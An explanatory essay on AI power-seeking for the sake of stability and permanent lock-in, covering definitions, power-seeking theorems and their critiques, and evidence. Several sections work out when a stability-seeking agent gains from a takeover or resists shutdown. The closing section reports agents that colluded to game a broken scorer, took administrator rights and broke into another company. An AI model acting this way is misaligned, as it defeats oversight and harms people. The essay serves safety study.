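# Power-seeking for the sake of stability, and how a single authority could become permanent

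## What power, stability and lock-in mean

Power-seeking for the sake of stability means that a person, group, state or AI system gains or keeps control in order to stop the world, or part of it, from changing for the worse. The worry is that the resulting authority might become permanent. Suppose that an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory and kills tens of millions of people. The major governments respond by creating one agency with the right to inspect and close any laboratory on Earth, and they equip it with AI systems that detect violations and machines that enforce its orders. The agency does its job and there is no second outbreak. Forty years later, most people want to abolish it but can't. Its officials treat every plan to dismantle it as a step towards the next pandemic, and no army, court or electorate can overrule them. The same could happen with an AI system in place of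 the officials, if its designers built it to prevent pandemics and it wouldn't let them switch it off because a pandemic might follow.

Nobody in this story has to be wicked, or even enjoy ruling. But it is hard to say exactly what has gone wrong without defining some terms, because writers on the subject use "power", "stability" and especially "lock-in" in several senses, and some of their disagreements are about what the words mean.

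### Power and aligned AI

Power here means whatever helps an agent reach a wide range of goals: money, force, computing capacity, and the obedience of other people. Social scientists more often define it by what happens in a conflict. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and call an actor powerful if it can get what it wants even when others resist. The two definitions mostly identify the same actors as powerful. With the first, broader definition, an observer can assess power before any conflict by counting soldiers, money and computer chips.

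Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping power because it is useful for other goals, whether or not the agent also wants power for its own sake. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. People can better protect what they value if they still have power later, and keeping power takes effort because others want it too. A liberal has reason to fear that fascists will one day take over, and a fascist has reason to fear the same of liberals and communists, so both have reason to entrench themselves. The general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources, is called instrumental convergence.

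An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its controllers intend, whether or not those goals are good. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AI to imitate his personality closely and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. From Stalin's point of view, those copies would be very well aligned. The AI in the pandemic story is misaligned if its designers meant to keep an off switch, but aligned if they meant to stop anyone, including themselves, from interfering with pandemic prevention. Nobody can remove it in either case, so solving the technical problem of alignment doesn't eliminate the worry.

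### Stability

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call an institution or any other feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. (They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) By probability they mean the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather and the DNA of unborn people as chance. This falls between a personal degree of belief, which would make stability depend on who is judging, and a fully objective probability, which might always be 0 or 1.

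Saying that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable means that the speaker is unsure whether it is durable or fragile. This is different from knowing that it has an even chance of collapsing.

Lock-in also requires far more stability than people usually mean when they call a regime stable. A government with a constant 1% chance of collapse each year has about a 46% chance of lasting 78 years, which is respectable by historical standards, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep its yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such lifespans feasible, though the definition of lock-in doesn't depend on whether they are right.

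An institution can also be stable against some things and not others. The pandemic agency's values might withstand riots, elections and invasions but still change whenever its directors change their minds. An institution also may or may not withstand value drift, which is unintended change over time in what a person, institution or AI system aims at.

### Single authorities and singletons

A single controlling authority is one decision-maker that no other actor can overrule or remove. It could be a person, a group, a state, an institution or an AI system. The idea overlaps with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively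 control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could thwart it. If all advanced cultures came to accept basically the same values, Bostrom would also count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that told people to favour others who follow it might also qualify, once enough people had adopted it for everybody else to find joining worthwhile. The inhabitants of a singleton could pursue conflicting aims and elect the people who set its goals, and a machine singleton could enforce only a few background conditions, so that hardly anyone noticed it from day to day. All of these singletons could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping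 an arms race.

Whether an authority is a singleton depends on who else is within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it.

A singleton and a single controlling authority are not always the same thing. In a democratic world republic, voters can dismiss every official, but nobody can dismiss the republic itself. A singleton made of converging values would have no identifiable decision-maker, and so no single controlling authority. Neither term implies permanence. An authority that can fend off all challengers will probably last, but it can still dissolve itself or change its mind. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he says only that one "might be perpetually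 stable" if surveillance, mind control or other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from arising.

### Three definitions of lock-in

"Lock-in" is supposed to name the point at which a possible outcome becomes certain. In *The precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's whole future, the philosopher Ord (2020) writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Stead and Hobbs similarly describe extreme power concentration as an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

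Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that calling a change "impossible" requires specifying which entities count and what options they have, and that this is often hard, for instance when the entities were created to dislike certain changes. Suppose the agency's enforcement machines could lay down their weapons tomorrow, and don't only because their makers built them not to want to. If what they "could" do includes things they would never choose, the agency counts as easy to change, which is clearly wrong. MacAskill makes nearly the same complaint about defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape. He thinks the central cases include those in which the people in power could alter society at any time but never will.

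*Value lock-in notes*, an earlier work by the physicist Jess Riedel (2021), defines lock-in by a mechanism and avoids the word "impossible". Values are locked in when they are held by an AGI singleton whose values don't change over time, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life originating on Earth. An advantage of this definition is that one can check, at least in principle, whether a singleton exists, whether it is an AGI and whether its values are fixed. But such a singleton is only one route to a permanent outcome. Two rival powers could bind themselves with a treaty that their AI systems enforce forever. Many independent groups could settle space in different directions, so that no central authority could ever form again. Both cases would settle a great deal without a global singleton. The definition is also too broad, because it includes an AGI singleton whose only fixed value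 is to carry out whatever people vote for. That singleton would lock in a procedure and leave nearly everything else open.

Riedel, writing later with Finnveden and Shulman, defined lock-in differently. Under their definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Suppose four forms of government each have a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run. Then a war ends, and one of them has a 97% chance while the others have 1% each. The end of the war was a lock-in event, and we can conclude this without deciding what the victors "can" do.

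Defining lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about the final outcome covers cases that a simpler definition, a high probability that a society's current state will persist, would miss. MacAskill gives two examples. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, never staying in one state for long. And whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after somebody builds aligned superintelligence could determine much of the final outcome, even if the dominant power's system of government changes beyond recognition over the following centuries.

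This definition is flawed too, because words like "notable" and "much smaller" set no threshold. If the four forms of government had moved from 25% each to 40, 20, 20 and 20, that would hardly be lock-in, but it is unclear where between 40% and 97% lock-in starts. MacAskill accepts this and concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. For him, the more basic idea is an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and changes the expected value of the future. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, but it shows how one might quantify lock-in.

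Under the later definition, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely than before. Oddly, this means that an outcome that was nearly certain all along never gets locked in, however permanent it turns out to be, because there was little uncertainty to lose. That seems tolerable, since the term is most useful for identifying moments when the outcome was still uncertain, and this definition does that better than its rivals.

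### Value lock-in

Much of the literature focuses on the values of whoever holds power. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularised the term "value lock-in" for an event that causes one value system, or one set of value systems, to persist for an extremely long time. In his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson describes it as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values determining the long-term future can no longer be altered, a definition that has the same difficulty as Ord's "impossible".

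Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in more exactly. Before some point in time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After that point, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it's very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

Only the values of powerful actors matter for lock-in. Billions of people could hold dissenting values in a locked-in world, as long as none of them would ever have any influence. The reduced subset may also contain several value systems, so a permanent standoff between two of them would qualify. The three authors are willing to speak of lock-in even if the condition doesn't last forever, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. One of their examples ends after a billion years, when civilisation meets aliens.

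### Four hard cases

Ord counts human extinction as a way of getting locked in, along with an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give it as an example of a lock-in event. It doesn't meet Riedel's 2021 definition, since a dead planet has no singleton and no values. Under the definition of global value lock-in, it's trivially true that all powerful actors hold values from a narrow set, because there are no such actors left. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, it's more than 50% likely that some other species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no such species ever appeared, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Whether extinction is a lock-in therefore depends on which feature of the world is specified, since it would settle whether there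 are humans but leave quite open whether there is a civilisation.

The Kim family has held power in North Korea for 78 years, since 1948, and through two successions. This shows how long a closed dictatorship can survive among rivals, but it isn't lock-in in the sense that matters here, although people often cite it as the nearest existing example. The regime is surely almost impossible for an ordinary North Korean to change, but not for the Chinese government or a faction of generals, so whether it is locked in again depends on who is trying to change it. It was never a singleton, because there are stronger states just across its borders. It fits the definition by uncertainty least of all. A regime with a 1% yearly risk of collapse has roughly even odds of lasting 78 years, so we can't tell from the Kims' record whether their regime will last for millennia or has been moderately lucky. The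 founding of the state in 1948 would have helped an observer a lot in predicting what Korea would be like in 1990, but hardly at all in predicting the year 10,000.

Article 79 of the German Basic Law of 1949 is an entrenched clause that forbids parliament from passing any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or the country's democratic and federal order. Yet under Article 146 the whole document lapses on the day the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and a conquering army could ignore it. The clause is stable against parliamentary majorities but little else, so it hardly narrows what Germany might look like in the distant future. MacAskill describes how an AGI could turn such a clause into lock-in. The AGI's goal would be to enforce the constitution, and it would control military and police machines. Its original version would be kept in storage so that people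 could reload it to check whether its successors had strayed. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of asking the Supreme Court.

He also thinks the American founders may have already caused some of their values to last for an extremely long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. Dating the lock-in to the eighteenth century would still be odd, because uncertainty about the far future would fall sharply when somebody built those institutions. The Constitution would be one of the causes.

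**A society that has finished reflecting.** A free and well-informed society might argue about its values for ten thousand years, hear every objection anyone can think of, and stop changing its mind, although it still would if someone produced a new argument. By Ord's wording it isn't locked in, because change remains possible and even easy. By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition it is locked in as firmly as a society whose dictator made his own hunches permanent. The three list this as a downside of their definition, and it probably comes with any definition that refers only to probabilities. The two societies differ in how they arrived at their values and in how they would respond to a good objection, but a forecast of where they will end up includes neither. Calling something lock-in therefore doesn't settle whether it is bad.

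### Other things that go by the same name

Economists were the first to use the term lock-in. In the 1980s Paul David and W. Brian Arthur used it, along with path dependence, to explain how small early accidents can lead a market to settle on one technology. In Arthur's model, two technologies compete, and buyers arrive in random order, some preferring A and others B. Each technology becomes more useful to everybody as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer who prefers B values it ten units above A, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its value. Once A leads by more than ten adopters, even people who prefer B buy A, and nobody buys B again. The winner depends on which buyers happened to arrive first, and it needn't be the better technology. David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, though economists have disputed whether it's worse than its competitors.

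Both literatures describe an early event that could have gone otherwise and has lasting effects. But the QWERTY keyboard persists because it is hard for each typist to switch alone, not because anyone defends it. An easy way of switching together, or a device that made typing obsolete, would replace it without resistance. The pandemic agency, by contrast, notices attempts to replace it and acts against them. The time spans also differ, since the keyboard's kind of lock-in lasts decades and the agency's could last millions of years.

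More recently, some AI researchers have begun to use "lock-in" for dependence on AI products. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses the term to mean excessive reliance on AI systems that erodes human skills and leaves people, firms and whole countries vulnerable when the systems become unavailable or compromised. This is a sensible worry, but it's nearly the reverse of the worry about permanent authority, because the harm comes from AI that stops working rather than, as in the pandemic story, from AI that nobody can stop. If a hospital's doctors can no longer read X-rays without software, they can be retrained over some painful years, with little effect on the distant future. Dependence could still help an authority entrench itself, because people who can't do without a system will hesitate to remove whoever runs it. Stead and Hobbs list technological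 dependency and the lock-in of values as separate mechanisms by which concentrated power might become impossible to contest.

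## Why an AI that wants stability might seek power

An AI could end up like the pandemic agency without anybody having built it to want to rule. The standard argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has goals that depend on what the world is like a long time from now.
2. Power helps with most goals, including these.
3. The AI can get more power than it has.
4. Therefore it will try to.

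The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because an agent can find power useful and still turn it down. Bostrom makes the same leap in his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence. He argues that certain intermediate aims are useful for many final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates the two claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that a catastrophe would require an AI to pursue power to a degree that, if it succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

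Thorstad criticizes a longer version of the argument, by Joe Carlsmith, which assumes misalignment. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and this will be an existential catastrophe. The argument about stability doesn't need the claim about misalignment, since even an aligned AI could become impossible to remove in the pandemic story.

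### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the second premise a mathematical form. In a simplified case, an agent chooses between two paths. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent takes the path that leads to the outcome with the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to be the highest, and three of the four are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

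Suppose the left outcome is that the agent is shut down. Avoiding shutdown is then best under three-quarters of random value assignments, and with 99 outcomes on the right the figure would be 99%. The agents go right because what they want is more likely to be there, not because any of them values survival or freedom of choice for its own sake.

The result doesn't assume any particular distribution of values. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 10 and the other outcomes at 1, 2 and 3, so it prefers shutdown. There are 24 ways to shuffle these numbers among the four outcomes. The 10 lands on shutdown in six of them and on one of the three outcomes on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whatever values one starts from, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. Their theorem covers an agent that moves through a finite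 set of states and collects a reward in each. If the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and the agent can't reach either set by any other route, then the action with more options tends to be optimal.

They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

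Here V\* is the total reward the agent would collect from state s if it acted optimally, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has power 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states, its power is 3/4.

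Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal behaviour, and they expected future work to extend it to the behaviour that real training produces. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents who weigh the future almost as heavily as the present would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The best choice also isn't always the one that brings more power, because a less powerful state can be closer to the outcome an agent prefers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one step leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the step to the less powerful state is the better one with probability 2/3.

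### A goal that is never finished

The theorem is about agents whose goals nobody knows. If we know that an agent wants some condition to persist, we can work out directly what it gains from more control, without counting value assignments.

Suppose the condition is "no engineered pandemic", and that each year it has the same independent chance of surviving.

| Chance of surviving each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Average time until it fails |
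|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

Cutting the yearly risk that a condition ends from 1% to 0.1% raises its chance of lasting 100 years by 54 percentage points. Cutting the risk again to 0.01% adds only about nine points, so an agent that cares about one century soon has little left to gain. If the agent cares about a thousand years, the second cut adds 54 points. If it wants the condition to last as many years as possible, each tenfold cut adds more than the last, with average gains of 900 years, then 9,000, then 90,000.

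The remaining risk comes mostly from what other people might do. A laboratory could resume forbidden work, a new government could cut the inspection budget, or engineers could switch the agent off for maintenance and not switch it on again. If an agent judges everything by whether the condition persists, each person who can act independently adds a little to the yearly risk. This is why a modest-sounding goal can lack a natural stopping point. The agent never finishes maintaining the condition, whereas a task like fetching coffee is more or less done once the coffee is on the table.

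The same arithmetic shows how much risk such an agent would accept. Suppose an attempt to take control either succeeds and raises the condition's yearly chance of survival from 99% to 99.9%, or fails and ends the condition at once. The condition has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years if the agent does nothing, and a 90% chance if the attempt succeeds. An agent that cares only about the condition lasting that long should make the attempt unless the chance of failure exceeds about 60%, since even a 41% chance of success, multiplied by 90%, is slightly better than 37%. If the yearly chance of survival is already 99.9% and success would raise it to 99.99%, the agent should accept a chance of failure of at most 9%. So the agent has the most reason to attempt a takeover when the world is dangerous, which is also when people are most likely to give an AI the job of preserving stability.

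These numbers assume that more control means less risk. But an attempt to take control might provoke a war or leave the whole world dependent on one system that can break, and then an agent that wanted stability would have reason not to take control. The danger also depends on what the agent is trying to preserve. If it is trying to preserve the whole present state of affairs, that includes people's ability to govern themselves and switch the agent off, so a takeover would immediately violate its goal. However, the agent would also count a peaceful revolution or a new religion as a failure. A narrow goal, such as preventing pandemics, is more dangerous because the agent can sacrifice everything else to protect it.

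### What would make it stop

The simplest remedy is a time limit. If the agent cares only about the next ten years, yearly safety of 99% already gives it a 90% chance of success, and 99.9% would give it 99%. It should then accept at most about a 9% chance of failure in the attempt described above, instead of 60%. Discounting is a softer limit. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, the agent expects the equivalent of 50 full years at 99% yearly safety and 91 at 99.9%. Perfect safety would give it 100, so the amount it can gain is limited. However, people who want permanent protection won't want it to expire. They could keep renewing a ten-year term, but this works only if the agent doesn't care about being renewed, since caring would give it a long-term goal again.

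Designers could instead give the agent a target, say a 90% chance that the condition lasts a century. In a world with 99% yearly safety, it would have to cut the risk by about nine-tenths, which might already require a lot of control, but after that it would have no reason to continue. If the goal is worded so that the agent tries to *maximise* the probability of having met the target, however, it will always have a reason to continue, because it can always double-check, build in a margin or guard against errors in its own estimate. A target also doesn't forbid overshooting. If a plan to inspect laboratories and a plan to rule the world both meet the 90% target, the agent is indifferent between them unless something else in its goals favours one.

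A large enough penalty on side effects would remove an agent's incentive to take over for the sake of stability. Suppose a full century without a pandemic counts as 1 unit of value, and a takeover would raise the yearly chance of avoiding a pandemic from 99% to 99.9%. The takeover would then add 0.54 units of expected value, so any penalty above 0.54 for the disruption would outweigh the gain. The designers would have to ensure that the penalty also covers a takeover made in small steps, none of which looks disruptive. They would also have to penalise only the changes that the agent itself causes, because penalising changes caused by anyone would recreate the stability goal and give the agent another reason to restrain other people.

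Thorstad lists other ways philosophers and decision theorists block extreme trade-offs, including upper bounds on utility, risk aversion, and moral side-constraints that rule out certain acts whatever their benefits. An upper bound would help with an agent that adds up years without limit, but would do little to restrain one that cares about the probability of lasting a century, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Risk aversion could encourage or discourage a takeover, because both taking over and leaving everyone else free are risky.

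He also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's value by that probability or its square. In the example above, a takeover that people have a 10% chance of finding acceptable would score at most 0.09, against 0.37 for doing nothing, so the agent wouldn't attempt one. But a powerful agent can influence what people will later judge. Thorstad doesn't claim that these fixes are certain to work. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why simple fixes would fail, and the theorems don't provide that explanation.

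### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's general objection is that the theorems don't support the claim people use them for. Turner and colleagues show at most that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. That would matter if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, since people couldn't easily switch it off, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Since "power" in the formal sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, an agent could also seek it for a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

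Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects most strongly to the shuffling of values. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values over these four outcomes would make him prefer a crime. We can't infer from this how he will behave, because he could not easily have ended up with the shuffled values. He got his actual values from his upbringing, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, developers train AI systems towards particular values, imperfectly but not at random.

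This criticism of the theorem seems right, and it shows why the argument from stability is in one respect stronger. That argument doesn't depend on random values, because it starts from a goal that someone has deliberately chosen, and the gain from control follows from that goal. But it applies only to systems that have such a goal, without a limit and with little else to weigh against it, and nothing suggests that most systems will.

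Thorstad makes a related point with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the logic of the theorem most agents would go there. If defenders of the theorem accept this, developers have an easy fix, which is to build a Dreamland. If they reply instead that a clever agent would treat all those states as much the same, they give up counting states, which was how they showed that agents avoid shutdown. The second reply seems better, because what matters is how many outcomes an agent regards as different. An agent that wants to prevent pandemics would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, since it can't prevent anything from either.

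The objection about degree is harder to answer. Thorstad's first paper closely examines an earlier power-seeking theorem, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. They imagine a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever its resources are useful elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region, but only up to some maximum amount *c*, it still strips the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent cares about the region where humans live, and can choose a large number.

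Whether a large weight on human freedom is enough to restrain an AI that wants stability depends on how the designers write its goal. An agent that wants a condition to last one century can never gain more than 1 unit by taking power, so any weight on human freedom above 1 will restrain it. An agent that adds up years has no such limit, so however much it cares about human freedom, a large enough cut in risk could add enough years to outweigh it. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad calls this misalignment "rapid swamping", meaning that the agent values something so strongly that amounts it could feasibly obtain would outweigh the badness of disempowering everyone. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect AI systems like this. But a system told to maximise how long something lasts would be one, and people could want that from a guardian without being malicious or careless.

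Thorstad also argues that writers on this subject imagine agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. Much of the evidence for misaligned goals comes from very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The case is relevant because it shows a useful means becoming an end, but Thorstad doubts that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and correctly explained why this would be wrong.

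One reply is that a correct answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave during a long task, when it has something to gain. Thorstad grants that understanding what is wrong differs from being motivated to avoid it, but says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing must argue for that. Evidence from 2026 bears on whether it is missing.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found that with very few assumptions about an agent's designers, only a few instrumental aims remain convergent. An agent will tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Thorstad thinks this weakens the argument for power-seeking because power isn't on the list, and Gallow points out that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. But wanting to leave less to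 chance is close to wanting stability. If Gallow is right, a mild preference for a predictable world may be more common among possible agents than a preference for power.

### How far power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards state by state, and considers any agent that maximises expected utility in a finite sequence of choices. He counts such an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

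Tarsney makes "wider" precise in several ways. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing capacity roughly does, practically any agent will choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. With some idealisation, staying alive and gathering information count as forms of power in this sense. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely look like this, because nearly every action closes off some options.

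His negative result is that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving 8.3% for each of the rest. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it can eliminate the risk of that disaster. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. The question of which option gives more power therefore has no answer until we know something about the agent's goals.

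Goals about stability differ in the kind of power they require. An AI that has to prevent pandemics needs to rule out only one sort of disaster, so a veto would be enough. An AI that has to preserve one particular constitution or way of life needs the power to steer events, because it wants a single outcome out of very many. The first kind of goal is easier to tolerate, although a reliable veto over everything that might cause a pandemic would still be a lot of power.

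Tarsney thinks the positive results are most informative about agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Almost every agent he considers would find such power attractive, unless it expects to do very well anyway or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. In a world with many strong actors, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to seize it is dangerous, instrumental convergence might have little predictive value. This agrees with the persistence calculation, in which the agent gambles when its prospects are poor and success would make persistence nearly certain.

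Defenders can take two further replies from Tarsney. First, he remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so the argument doesn't need to cover most agents. Second, although some agents might dislike power for its own sake, someone who knows nothing about an agent's values has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The second reply fails against Thorstad if developers can reliably train agents to dislike power. Tarsney doesn't argue that they can't, and says it's unclear how hard alignment will be.

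He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If four friends order a pizza, and each would go along with any topping the others suggest, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Stability goals rarely allow for this, because an agent that wants nobody to be able to bring about a certain change wants other people to lack the power to make it.

### Stated preferences about shutdown and resources

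Researchers can ask current AI systems whether they would rather survive, keep their values or gain resources. In a study by Mazeika and colleagues, 23 language models chose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes. The researchers fitted a utility score to each outcome, which is higher the more often a model prefers that outcome. The choices were quite coherent, and more so in larger models. Some models appeared to value their own well-being above that of humans. If these choices reflect what the models value, premise 1 is already partly true.

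*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences survive a change of task. The study used five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 outcomes in six groups. One group was about the model itself, such as being replaced, stopping its own shutdown or stopping an edit to its values. Another was about AI in general, such as an AI gaining internet access or 100 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI). The models faced the same choices between outcomes in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing, and made 122,500 choices in all.

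The broad order of the 50 outcomes was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings (1 means an identical order). But 61% of outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied by a factor of about 2.5 for the typical pair. In the school-essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions in the video-script setting and in none in the other three settings.

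Trhlik and colleagues list self-preservation among the least stable subjects, but the models' ranking of outcomes about themselves varied less than the value they gave those outcomes relative to others. In three of the five models, the ranking was exactly the same in every setting. It changed somewhat in Claude and a good deal in Mistral Small 4, where the correlation fell to 0.40 for the worst pair of settings. Measured against a gain of a million dollars, the value of these outcomes changed by a factor of about 2.2 between settings.

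In all of these results, the models were choosing between sentences. A model that prefers "stop shutdown" in a questionnaire hasn't resisted anything, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. The results also don't indicate that the models want stability. An agent that would do a great deal to keep the world in a certain condition needs a goal that doesn't change when somebody asks for a video script, and these models mostly show rough priorities with shifting weights.

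### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents gained power that nobody had given them, in pursuit of a goal that had little to do with power. OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a channel to communicate through, and began to work together. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

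The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

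METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which they already had a way of producing. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers by the intended method, but OpenAI hadn't switched that check on. They broke into another company's systems partly to learn how to get past it.

This fits premise 2 well. The agents gathered access, information and the help of other agents because these were useful for something else. In the period that METR studied, they also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The aim of getting a passing score on a broken test was enough to lead to this behavior, so nobody had to train the agents to value control over other computers or each other.

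The incident also weakens Thorstad's point about moral understanding. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. So a system can know that something is wrong, state it in its own reasoning and do it anyway. The harm was far from catastrophic, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse.

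The agents' treatment of their own survival is harder to interpret. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their attempt at the task, and several crashed or ended their runs while passing useful information to the others. An agent that valued its own continuation above everything wouldn't do this. But the agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and pressed at least one by pointing out that its score was already worthless, so the volunteers often had little to lose. This suggests that the agents cared about their runs mainly as a means to a score, and gave them up once the runs were no longer useful for that.

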